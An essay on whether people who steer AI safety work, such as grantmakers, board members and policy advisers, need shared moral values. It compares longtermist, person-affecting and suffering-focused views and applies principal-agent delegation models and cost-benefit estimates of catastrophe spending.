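# Do the People Who Steer AI Safety Work Need Shared Moral Values?

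## What counts as steering, and what "shared values" can mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in it study AI alignment (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend), test new systems for dangerous abilities, and advise governments on rules. A small number of them also decide what the others work on, by running organisations, making grants, writing research agendas and sitting on boards. Many came to the field through effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Within that movement, people often ask whether a candidate for such a post is "value-aligned". They disagree about how much the answer should matter, partly because they use the phrase to mean different things.

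### One budget, three moral views

Suppose a grantmaker has $30 million and three applicants, each of whom could use all of it. A research group wants to lower the risk that AI systems wipe out humanity. A second group wants to keep future AI systems from causing suffering on an enormous scale. A health charity wants to fix faulty diagnostic software that is killing hospital patients now.

Suppose also that everyone agrees on the facts (the numbers here are invented). The extinction project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in two million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 4,000 of them in expectation, and if another 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, it saves 50,000 of those lives too. The suffering project would cut by one in ten million the chance of a future in which 100 billion beings suffer severely, which spares 10,000 beings in expectation.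 The hospital project would save 5,000 patients. Count a death and a life of severe suffering as equally bad, and the totals come out like this:

| Project | Only people alive now count | Future lives count too | Deaths now and severe suffering count, future happy lives do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 4,000 | 54,000 | 4,000 |
| Prevent vast suffering | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Repair hospital software | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

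A different project wins in each column, though all three columns use the same forecasts. The grantmaker's moral view determines whose lives, and which parts of them, are counted. Facts can also change the winner. If the extinction project turned out to be twice as effective, it would save 8,000 people now alive, and a grantmaker who cares only about the living would fund it ahead of the hospitals.

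The columns are crude versions of named views. The left-hand one is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those alive now. On such a view, the billions who would never be born after an extinction lose nothing, because they never exist. Some versions do count future people who will exist whatever anyone chooses, so the zero in the table applies only to the narrowest kind. The middle column is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in the strong version, the dominant one.

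The right-hand column is one form of suffering-focused ethics. In their introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding define them as giving "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering", usually severe suffering, and add that the category has no sharp boundary. On some of these views, minimising suffering is the only moral duty. Others also give some weight to happiness, combine the duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, or apply the priority to public policy but not to private conduct. So two people who call themselves suffering-focused can still disagree about the grantmaker's table.

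Two terms, "existential risk" and "s-risk", are associated with these views. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. Most people hold none of these views. They think that one should not kill, and should protect those alive, care for one's children and grandchildren, and be fair. "Ordinary morality" is a convenient label for these beliefs.

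A grantmaker need not pick one column. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism's giving pledge, has argued for hedging between moral views. In MacAskill (2019), *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the rule is to multiply the worth of an option on each moral view by one's credence in that view, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total:

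expected worth of an option = Σ (credence in a view × worth of the option on that view)

For a grantmaker torn between the left-hand and middle columns, with credence p in longtermism, this makes the extinction project worth 4,000 + 50,000p and the hospitals 5,000, so she should switch to the extinction project once p passes 2 percent. This very low threshold shows how easily a view that assigns large values can dominate the calculation, though it depends on the strong assumption that both views can be measured on one scale. Hedging can also pull the other way. MacAskill points out that some moral views give family, friends or compatriots at least a hundred times the weight of distant strangers, whereas thirty years of investment at a 5 percent real return multiplies a donation by only 4.3. A moral weight can therefore matter far more to a donor than the financial questions that usually get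 the attention.

### Steering and execution

A steering role is a job whose holder chooses goals or priorities for AI safety work. Grantmakers, directors, board members, senior policy advisers and people who set research agendas have such roles. Someone in an execution role carries out tasks that another person has set. Examples include an engineer who builds a test to a written specification and an accountant who runs the payroll.

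Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017) shows how much discretion a real grantmaker can have. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large funder. Nick Beckstead led its grantmaking to the effective altruism community and investigated a $2.5 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups. He decided what would count as success, assigned probabilities to it, and planned to recommend a renewal of between $1.25 million and $2.5 million depending on the results. At a higher level, the funder has to divide its money between global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include advanced AI. This is the same problem the invented grantmaker faces.

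Board members steer less directly. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds the AI systems and can replace them at any time, and a Foundation committee governs safety and security practices at both organizations.

Job titles are a poor guide to who steers. In *Founding Generalist*, Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety programmes, advertised a job that includes working with the leadership to decide which programmes to run, which is steering. The job also includes building relationships and helping with recruitment, which sound like execution. Kairos asks for "deep alignment with our mission". Whether that is reasonable presumably depends on how much of the job is choosing programmes rather than keeping them going.

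### What people have meant by "value-aligned"

The Centre for Effective Altruism has written of the need for "talented and value-aligned people" who will move to whichever problems matter most. The phrase "value-aligned" leaves open which values these people should share.

The 2017 grant write-up uses "value-aligned" in two ways. Open Philanthropy called the leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism "fairly value-aligned with us in terms of this goal", the goal being growth of the effective altruism community. People with very different moral theories could agree on that aim. Further down, the phrase describes the Centre's other donors, whose values matter for a financial reason. A funder ordinarily worries that its grant will only free other donors to spend their money elsewhere, but this matters less if those donors want much the same things, because they will probably spend the money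 on something the funder also likes. These judgements came from inside a small circle, whose members may not have felt the need to define the term. The Centre's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) discloses that Beckstead was one of the Centre's own trustees.

MacAskill calls money value-aligned when the donors behind it "share your values and general worldview" as well as supporting the same cause. If you discovered a better cause, these donors would be reasonably likely to follow you to it, while a donor who simply likes your present cause would keep supporting it. The definition is clear and useful, but it covers more than morality because a "general worldview" includes beliefs about how the world works.

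Critics inside the movement, writing as ConcernedEAs (2023), complained in *What actually is “value-alignment”?* that people who say "value-aligned" usually mean acceptance of "EA orthodoxy" rather than a commitment to doing the most good. The group used that name for a package of longtermism, utilitarianism, a particular style of probabilistic reasoning, faith in technocratic philanthropy, an optimistic reading of history and a particular way of studying existential risk. Only some of these are moral views. The group's evidence is its members' own observation of the community, which doesn't show how common this usage is.

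A reader who replied to the post agreed that people use the term this way but argued that they are misusing it. The reader defined a value-aligned person as someone who values benefits to others enough to make personal sacrifices for them, and who believes that helping more is better than helping less. The reader then imagined a socialist who sabotages shipments of foreign aid, sincerely believing this to be the best way to help, but who would stop and give to effective charities if persuaded of different facts. The saboteur is value-aligned by this definition, though I doubt that would reassure many hiring managers.

 

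In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI publicly promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not define "value-aligned". Since "safety-conscious" appears separately, "value-aligned" presumably means something more than concern for safety, but a rival laboratory could not have told from the text whether it qualified.

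OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause as being about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing them, and did not mention values. The company's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits the promise, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The statement refers more loosely to periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts.

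### Four things that can come apart

These usages mix four things: moral values, empirical beliefs about AI, motivation, and membership of a community. "Shared values" is best used only for agreement on what matters morally. Four invented board members, each differing from the rest of the board in only one respect, show why.

Amina is a longtermist, like her colleagues, but she thinks that advanced AI is a century away and that engineered pandemics are the urgent danger, so she votes against most AI grants. Her colleagues may start to question her values, even though they disagree with her about a forecast, which evidence could settle. MacAskill's essay has a similar, real case. He cites estimates that it costs $3,500 to save a life by distributing bednets against malaria and about $7 million for the US government to save one at home. Someone who values all lives equally and learns those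 figures will move their money abroad without changing their moral views.

Daniel shares the board's forecasts but not its longtermism. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years, and he cares about the people it would kill, so he votes with the longtermists on most grants to prevent extinction. But he will vote against funding work that could only benefit people in the distant future, and better forecasting will not change his mind. He does have what one might call mission alignment, which means he cares enough about the organisation's stated aim to act on it unsupervised, whatever his moral reasons for caring. Mission alignment depends on the mission staying the same, though, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) shows that it may not.

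Wei agrees with the board about both morality and AI, but he took his seat for the prestige, skims the papers and approves his friends' proposals. A test of his moral opinions would not reveal these failings. MacAskill distinguishes this sort of failing from a change of values and discusses different remedies for each. A donor who fears her own future weakness of will can lock the money into a fund that pays out only to charities. If she expects her values to change, he thinks she should defer to her later self, provided the change comes from careful reflection and not from bias or self-interest.

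Ruth, a retired arms-control negotiator, reached the same moral and factual conclusions as the board by her own route. She works for it unpaid in the evenings and has never been to an effective altruism meeting. A selection panel that listens for familiar vocabulary would probably pass her over. Membership can also lapse while everything else stays the same. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes a trend of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now identify only as people working on AI safety.

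### Three questions

The question of whether people who steer AI safety need shared moral values also means different things depending on who has to share them.

One question is whether the person steering must hold certain values, such as longtermist ones. This requirement concerns which values a director holds, so she could meet it even if everyone she worked with disagreed with her.

Colleagues share values with one another when their values are similar, whatever those values are. Five board members who care only about people alive today share values, even though all five would fail a test for longtermism. When most of a team or field agrees in this way, it has value homogeneity, which critics say makes a group slow to notice its own mistakes.

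Another question is whether stakeholders must share the values of the people who steer. Stakeholders here are those whom the people who steer answer to, depend on or affect through their decisions: donors, governments, companies and the public. Nobody can screen them for their values as an employer might screen job applicants. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". If that is right, the people who steer will have to act with, and on behalf of, many people who have never heard of longtermism.

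## The case for shared values in steering roles

The case for shared values starts from the fact that nobody can audit a grantmaker's judgement the way an auditor can check a charity's books. The charity can hire an accountant without asking about her moral views, because her work can be checked afterwards.

### Judgement that nobody can check

An employer can tell a grant officer with $5 million for AI safety research to fund work that makes catastrophes less likely, but it can't tell her in advance which of two half-formed research ideas is more promising. She also has to decide whose references to believe, which applicants deserve help with a weak proposal, and when to stop asking questions. Her instructions don't settle these questions, so she falls back on what she herself wants to achieve. If she cares more about present-day harms than her employer does, that preference will affect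 many small choices even if she follows every rule.

Her employer will also struggle to find out later. When she rejects a proposal, nobody sees what the project would have achieved. When she funds one and no catastrophe follows, the project may have helped or made no difference. Researchers have the same trouble with their own work. Forethought is a small organisation that studies how to manage the transition to AI systems far more capable than people. In the discussion under Lizka's *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, a new colleague who used to do empirical research wrote that they missed the quicker feedback from reality.

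Some errors will become apparent only when it is too late to fix them. A funder that spends five years building up the wrong kind of research can't recover that time, and no one would be left to learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. If an employer can neither specify good work beforehand nor recognise it afterwards, its main remaining form of control is choosing whom to hire. On this argument, it should hire someone who shares its goals.

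### Hard ops, soft ops and promotion

The argument applies to some jobs much more than others. Topaz, agucova and Bates distinguished two kinds of job in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* in April 2026, when Kairos and Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety groups, were launching a joint training programme. They call finance, law and human resources "hard ops", and think an experienced professional who knows nothing about AI safety can usually do these jobs. "Soft ops" covers programme management, talent management and generalist posts, including grantmaking. They think these jobs depend less on expertise in one trade than on a detailed picture of the field, and require "real mission alignment" and enough context to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

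They base this on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about thirty senior leaders. They say a non-research vacancy often draws hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Because the figure combines all three requirements, it doesn't show how many applicants cared too little about the mission and how many just knew too little about AI safety. The post also advertised the new programme, a three-month residency for generalists, so they had some reason to stress the shortage.

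The distinction between hard and soft ops only roughly matches the one between execution and steering. A programme manager who books rooms and follows up with speakers works in soft ops but steers very little. A finance director, whose role is hard ops, may determine whether the organisation can start a new programme by deciding how many months of reserves to hold.

People also move between jobs. In an online discussion of the same shortage, someone who used to run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand said an employer can either hire a person who doesn't share its values and severely limit their promotion, which may create odd dynamics, or look for a reasonable level of value alignment and a grasp of strategy from the start. The commenter thought a limit might suit an accountant, who may be content to stay one. But another organisation might later hire the accountant for a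 role that doesn't suit them, which could harm the field.

The commenter admitted to having managed only a few people, most of them part-time. Employers can also hire a programme assistant for her competence, watch her work for three years, and consider her aims only when a steering job comes up. By then they will know more about her than any interview could have revealed. This works less well in a tiny organisation, where the director may leave and the assistant may be in charge within months. The employer would also have to warn her early on that promotion depends on more than good work.

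### Premises that a team does not want to reargue

Shared values might also save time. A research team that must settle whether future people matter before discussing any project will finish few projects. The exchange at Forethought is useful because its participants tried to identify which premises a team must share, and disagreed.

Lizka, one of six researchers on a staff of nine, considered the team's range of worldviews too narrow. A reader mostly agreed but thought that hiring proponents of "AI as normal technology" would probably be "frustrating and unproductive". These proponents argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. The reader wanted colleagues to accept that superintelligent AI is possible and likely to come this century, and that one should be somewhat longtermist, altruistic and cosmopolitan (giving people moral weight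 wherever they live). Beyond that, the reader thought disagreement about timelines, threats and research methods could be useful.

Lizka accepted that constantly reopening foundational questions would be frustrating, but thought some disagreement should go deeper than the reader wanted. Lizka argued that even ordinary talk of "alignment" or "an AI" may carry unexamined assumptions. Lizka would rule out only projects that start from a strong belief that AI won't change the world much. Another commenter wouldn't rule out even those, since someone with that belief might work on space governance, or write up the case for that view and answer objections. Another participant's shortlist of exciting recruits included someone who doesn't believe at all that AI will drive explosive growth. This participant judged recruits by whether they and the team would achieve much more together than apart, and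 someone who already agrees with the team about everything may do poorly on that test.

The reader's basics include two forecasts as well as moral views, and the people the reader expected to be frustrating stood out for how they expect AI to develop. The exchange therefore supports the claim that a team needs some common ground, but much of that ground is empirical. The participants also mostly like Forethought, and none of them measured how much time arguments over first principles had taken. That kind of evidence has to come from the wider research on teams.

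### What a biased agent costs

Economists have a model of how much disagreement an employer can tolerate, and Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* helped start a large literature on it. In the model, a "principal" wants a decision to fit some fact about the world, called the state. Only an "agent" can observe the state, and the agent's preferences differ from the principal's.

Let the principal be a board, the agent a grant officer, and the decision the size of a grant. The right size could be anything from 0 to 100 thousand dollars, with every figure equally likely. The officer has studied the proposal and knows the right size, but she likes large grants. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, write out the standard version, in which the two sides suffer these losses:

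board's loss = (grant − right size)²

officer's loss = (grant − right size − bias)²

Because the loss is the square of the error, an error of 40 does four times as much damage as an error of 20. An officer who is free to choose the amount minimises her own loss by paying the right size plus her bias, so the board always loses the square of the bias. A board that decides without her does best to pay the average, 50, and its expected loss is the variance of the right size. For a uniform range of 100, that variance is 100² ÷ 12, or about 833.

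The board should therefore give the officer a free hand if

bias² < variance of the state

An officer with a bias of 20 causes damage of 400, so she is worth trusting. At a bias of 35 the damage rises to 1,225, and the board would do better to decide without her information. The break-even bias is about 29. If damage grew in proportion to the error instead of its square, the break-even would be 25, so squaring the error makes little difference here.

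The model supports the case for shared values up to a point, because a large enough difference in aims makes even a perfectly informed officer worse than having no officer. But the board can tolerate quite a lot of disagreement when it knows little itself, and it should also consider skill. An unbiased officer whose grants miss the right size by an average of 25, in either direction, produces a loss of at least 625, so the well-informed officer with a bias of 20 is the better hire. Topaz and colleagues report only a handful of suitable applicants for each vacancy, so employers may often have to choose between shared values and skill.

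### Managing without so much trust

Instead of delegating a decision, a board can usually ask for advice and decide for itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In the grant officer example, an officer with a bias of 20 would add 20 to every figure if the board believed her exact figures, so the board can't take them at face value. She can credibly convey only whether the right size is below or above 10. The board then pays 5 or 55, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right size is exactly 10, she would like to pay 30, which is halfway between 5 and 55, so she has no reason to lie at the boundary. The board can't use most of what she knows, and its expected loss is 608. With a bias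 of 35, she can't credibly convey anything.

A cap works better. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the rule for the best cap on an agent who already knows the state: set it at the average right size in the cases where the cap binds. In the example, this comes to 100 minus the bias, so an officer with a bias of 35 may pay up to 65. She overpays by 35 whenever the right size is below 30. Above that she pays 65, which is the average of the sizes between 30 and 100. The board's expected losses under each arrangement are:

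| Who decides | Officer's bias is 20 | Officer's bias is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Board, without advice | 833 | 833 |
| Board, after advice | 608 | 833 |
| Officer, with a free hand | 400 | 1,225 |
| Officer, under the best cap | 293 | 653 |

A simple rule thus makes the untrustworthy officer worth employing. Another device, studied by Ambrus and Egorov (2009) in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, is to require paperwork for certain choices. They assume that the paperwork is pure waste and find that the best contract can still include it. A funder might ask for a twenty-page justification of any grant above $60,000, so that an officer who mildly prefers large grants would propose one only when the case for it was strong.

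Formal control over the final decision helps less than one might expect. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Many grant decisions are a yes or no, and for these *Accept or Reject* shows that an uninformed principal who listens to the agent's recommendation gets the same outcome as one who delegates. A board that knows nothing about the proposals isn't protected by its right to approve them, because the agent recommends some poor projects along with enough good ones to make accepting every recommendation sensible.

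Monitoring can help if it shows the board the right answer. If the board could check a random third of the grants and correct them at no cost, the expected loss from the officer with a bias of 35 would fall from 1,225 to about 817, slightly better than deciding blind. But the case for shared values rests on the claim that boards often can't find the right answer, and where that is true, monitoring will do little. Caps and paperwork don't require the board to know the right answer, but the board must know which way the officer leans and have something it can limit. It can cap the size of a grant much more easily than a research director's taste in questions.

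The calculations so far also assume that the board knows how likely each grant size is to be right, which it may not in a new field. He and colleagues look for the arrangement that does best in the worst case, whatever the odds. Paying 50 every time could produce a loss as high as 2,500, if the right size is 0 or 100. Letting the officer with a bias of 35 choose the size never produces a loss above 1,225, so a board guarding against the worst case prefers this to a fixed grant, and would up to a bias of 50.

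He and colleagues also find a better rule, which combines a standard default with a separate range of larger choices. The limits of that range are set partly at random. For the same officer, the default is about 32 and the worst expected loss falls to about 1,041. They compare this to a university dean letting a department make standard salary offers but approving a much higher range for an exceptional candidate. A funder could treat its grant officers similarly.

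### Mistaken beliefs count as bias too

The bias in the equations can come from a difference in either values or factual beliefs. An officer may overpay by 20 because she values the work more than the board does, or because she shares the board's values but wrongly believes that such projects cost $20,000 more than they do. The board loses 400 either way. On a longtermist board with an AI safety budget, Amina, who shares the board's values but thinks that advanced AI is a century away, has a larger bias than Daniel, who shares the board's forecasts but not its longtermism.

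New evidence could correct Amina's bias, though not Daniel's. But if people working on AI safety get as little feedback as supporters of shared values assume, false beliefs will also last a long time. An employer who takes the supporters' argument seriously should ask about forecasts at least as carefully as about ethics.

The best agent may not be one who matches the principal perfectly. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies an agent whose beliefs differ from the principal's and who has to work to learn the truth. The principal does best with an agent who is less sure than she is about which option is right, because that agent will consider at least as many options as one who shares her beliefs exactly. Ball and Gao reach a related result for preferences. When information takes effort to gather, a principal can sometimes do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased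 one. She can forbid the choice a lazy agent would make without investigating, and she loses less by doing so when she would have chosen differently herself. Their result holds only when the bias is small, and only for some levels of required effort, so it doesn't justify hiring people who reject the organisation's purpose.

### Longtermism, or only the mission?

Choosing between projects that reduce extinction risk doesn't require longtermism. Suppose the earlier project, which cuts the risk by one in two million, competes with one that cuts it by one in four million. Someone who counts only people alive now expects the projects to save 4,000 and 2,000 lives. A longtermist expects them to save 54,000 and 27,000. Both prefer the first project and think it is twice as good as the second. Daniel's different values therefore don't bias his choice between two such projects, and they start to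 matter only when the budget could also go to hospitals or to work whose benefits all lie in the far future.

For an organisation with a settled aim, such as keeping AI from killing everyone, the argument therefore supports seeking candidates who are aligned with the mission and checking that their forecasts are sensible. Topaz and colleagues want people in soft ops to be committed to the mission, but they don't name a moral theory.

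Organisations that let staff choose their own aims have a better reason to ask about moral views. Forethought's possible topics include how to govern the resources of space and when digital minds might deserve moral consideration. A researcher who gives no weight to the distant future would probably rank these differently from one who does. Yet the official criteria for its senior research fellows, who set their own direction, don't mention longtermism. Forethought asks for people who care about "important questions related to navigating rapid AI progress", have their own ideas about what matters most, and can work without much guidance.

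A longtermist employer could reply that no mission statement can cover every situation. Two grant officers may agree about every project today and then disagree completely if AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering. Deeper moral agreement would make their decisions easier to predict. This is a fair point, especially for jobs that last many years. But people who broadly agree may still disagree about such questions. Lizka describes a common tendency at Forethought towards welfarism, the view that what matters is how well lives go, but MacAskill, who works there, lists rights for AIs among the subjects on which the team disagrees. He also worried that outsiders would think they had to share his worldview to join, and wanted to discourage that impression.

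In the model, bias is also measured against whatever the principal wants. A longtermist foundation can reasonably see a grantmaker who cares only about people alive today as biased. But a senior adviser in a government ministry works for a minister, and through the minister for voters, most of whom have never adopted longtermism. The adviser is the biased agent if their longtermism leads them to recommend something different from what voters would want given the same facts.

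## The case that ordinary morality is enough

A longtermist adviser gives a minister biased advice only where longtermism changes the advice. Several writers have argued that it seldom does on AI safety. They combine a forecast that AI could kill most people now alive within a few decades with the moral premise that mass death is terrible and worth a lot of effort to prevent. Although people fiercely dispute the forecast, few dispute the moral premise, even among those who have never thought about the distant future.

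### An argument about the next few decades

Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, complained that effective altruists often introduced AI risk by asking people to value their remote descendants as highly as themselves. Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the movement, thought this a roundabout way to interest people in something that might kill them, though he didn't reject the philosophy. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Anyone under about fifty therefore had a personal stake.

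In *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) made the same point with an imaginary parasite. In his example, someone studying bed nets discovers a new kind of malaria that will very likely wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. She has to persuade the world that the parasite is real, but she doesn't have to persuade anyone of the charitable philosophy that led her to study bed nets. Yglesias accepted that the claim about AI and extinction is very controversial, but thought that adding "and we should try really hard to stop that" doesn't make it more controversial.

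By then Cotra had brought her median forward to 2040. Those timelines are now out of date, and current ones differ. In Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026), forecasters put the first general AI system at October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) says 2050, if AGI comes this century. Most people alive today would be alive on either date, so the argument still holds.

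In February 2022, Neel Nanda argued in *Post 45* that at least a 1 percent chance of AI causing human extinction in his lifetime is enough to justify spending a career on the problem, as is at least a 0.1 percent chance of a pathogen doing so. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 percent.

Nanda is also an example of what he argues for. He works full-time on AI safety, leans towards person-affecting views, gives distant future people significantly less weight than people alive now, and doesn't really identify as a longtermist. He reports that these disagreements with colleagues have basically no important implications for what he does. But he was researching how AI models work internally, where moral views have few chances to affect the work, so a grantmaker would be a harder test of his argument.

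Alexander looked for decisions that longtermism would change and found them hard to construct. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the present generation is indifferent, while a longtermist prefers the chance to prevent the war. Nobody can really end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and Alexander admitted that he had included this option to make the numbers balance.

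All this supports doing something about AI, but a government also needs to know how much to spend.

### Why a democracy can't use the longtermist argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to give a figure without relying on longtermism. The best-known longtermist argument is that the future could hold an enormous number of happy people, so it would be an overwhelming moral loss if they never existed. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify spending too much.

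Suppose that 10 trillion people will live if humanity survives (an invented figure, and a modest one by longtermist standards). Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 million lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of what US agencies use, that would justify spending $70 trillion, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. If only the 330 million Americans alive today count, the same reduction would justify spending about $2.3 billion.

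Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that reasoned in the first way might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and most voters would stop supporting it. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it, and they also think it would be wrong to impose it.

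Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* supplies many of their risk estimates, disputed this in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that valuing people equally whenever they live doesn't commit anyone to demanding vast sacrifices, any more than valuing people equally wherever they live does, because a moral theory can include limits on what society may ask of its members. His own book suggests a modest level of spending, in which the world might eventually put 1 percent of its output toward protecting its future.

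Thornley answered that he and Shulman had meant only the best-known argument. He agreed that other longtermist arguments don't call for excessive spending, but thought they give a government no clear limit, because they don't specify how much a billion dollars must reduce risk to be worth spending. Ord seems right that longtermists needn't be extremists, but a finance ministry needs a limit on spending, and cost-benefit analysis provides one.

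### The calculation

American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis for rules on road safety and pollution. They estimate what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, mostly by looking at how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

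Shulman and Thornley apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent

If the risk is constant over time, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

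They then propose a package of measures for the decade, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that watches wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
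| Cut in each American's risk of death (multiply by 5/9) | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation (multiply by 330 million) | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 |

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life is $11.8 million, and regulators also use discount rates as low as 2 percent. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. They also round the cost up from about $320 billion and count no foreign lives. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed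 its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

Their own best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but no one has data on how often the package would prevent a catastrophe.

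### If the risk is ten times lower

Many people will find Ord's estimates too high. Suppose the true risk is a tenth of what he thinks, or about 0.185 percent per decade, and the package removes the same share of it as before. The risk cut and the benefits then shrink tenfold too, while the cost stays the same:

| Inputs | Benefit per dollar at the original risk | Benefit per dollar if the risk is ten times lower |
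|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million a life, 7 percent discount rate | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 0.5-point cut, $7 million a life, 7 percent discount rate | $8.10 | $0.80 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million a life, 3 percent discount rate | $20 | $2 |

The package now passes only on the most generous inputs, so someone who thinks catastrophes are unlikely can reject it without holding any unusual moral view.

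The longtermist argument works at much lower probabilities than the appeal to "you and everyone you know". A commenter on Alexander's post noted that even a one in a thousand risk from AI over the next thirty years would be an extremely important problem for a longtermist, whereas the other appeal needs a risk of at least about one percent. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says AI risk is worth working on even with modest assumptions about how many people it affects, because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected. He is less sure he would think it worth working on if the risk were very small.

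The AI part of the package is easier to justify than the whole. Of the $320 billion, about $300 billion would go to pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI. On the cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on AI pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is right, the spending would have to remove only 0.15 percent of that risk, or 1.5 percent if the risk is ten times lower. That seems a modest requirement, provided that somebody knows how to spend $10 billion usefully.

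Shulman and Thornley defend the pandemic measures separately. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) gets a far larger figure for AI alone. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk makes sense even if future generations are given no value. For the United States that is around $300 billion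 a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for the whole decade. The right amount depends heavily on how well the spending works, which is very uncertain.

Even so, these calculations justify a large effort on AI safety for anyone who thinks the danger isn't tiny and that money can reduce it. Someone could lead that effort without caring about the far future.

### Paying for what only the future gets

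Some projects would do little for people alive now. For example, a refuge stocked for survivors of a catastrophe would save very few of today's 8 billion people, but it might allow civilisation to recover. Shulman and Thornley call such projects "pure longtermist goods", and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending almost nothing on them.

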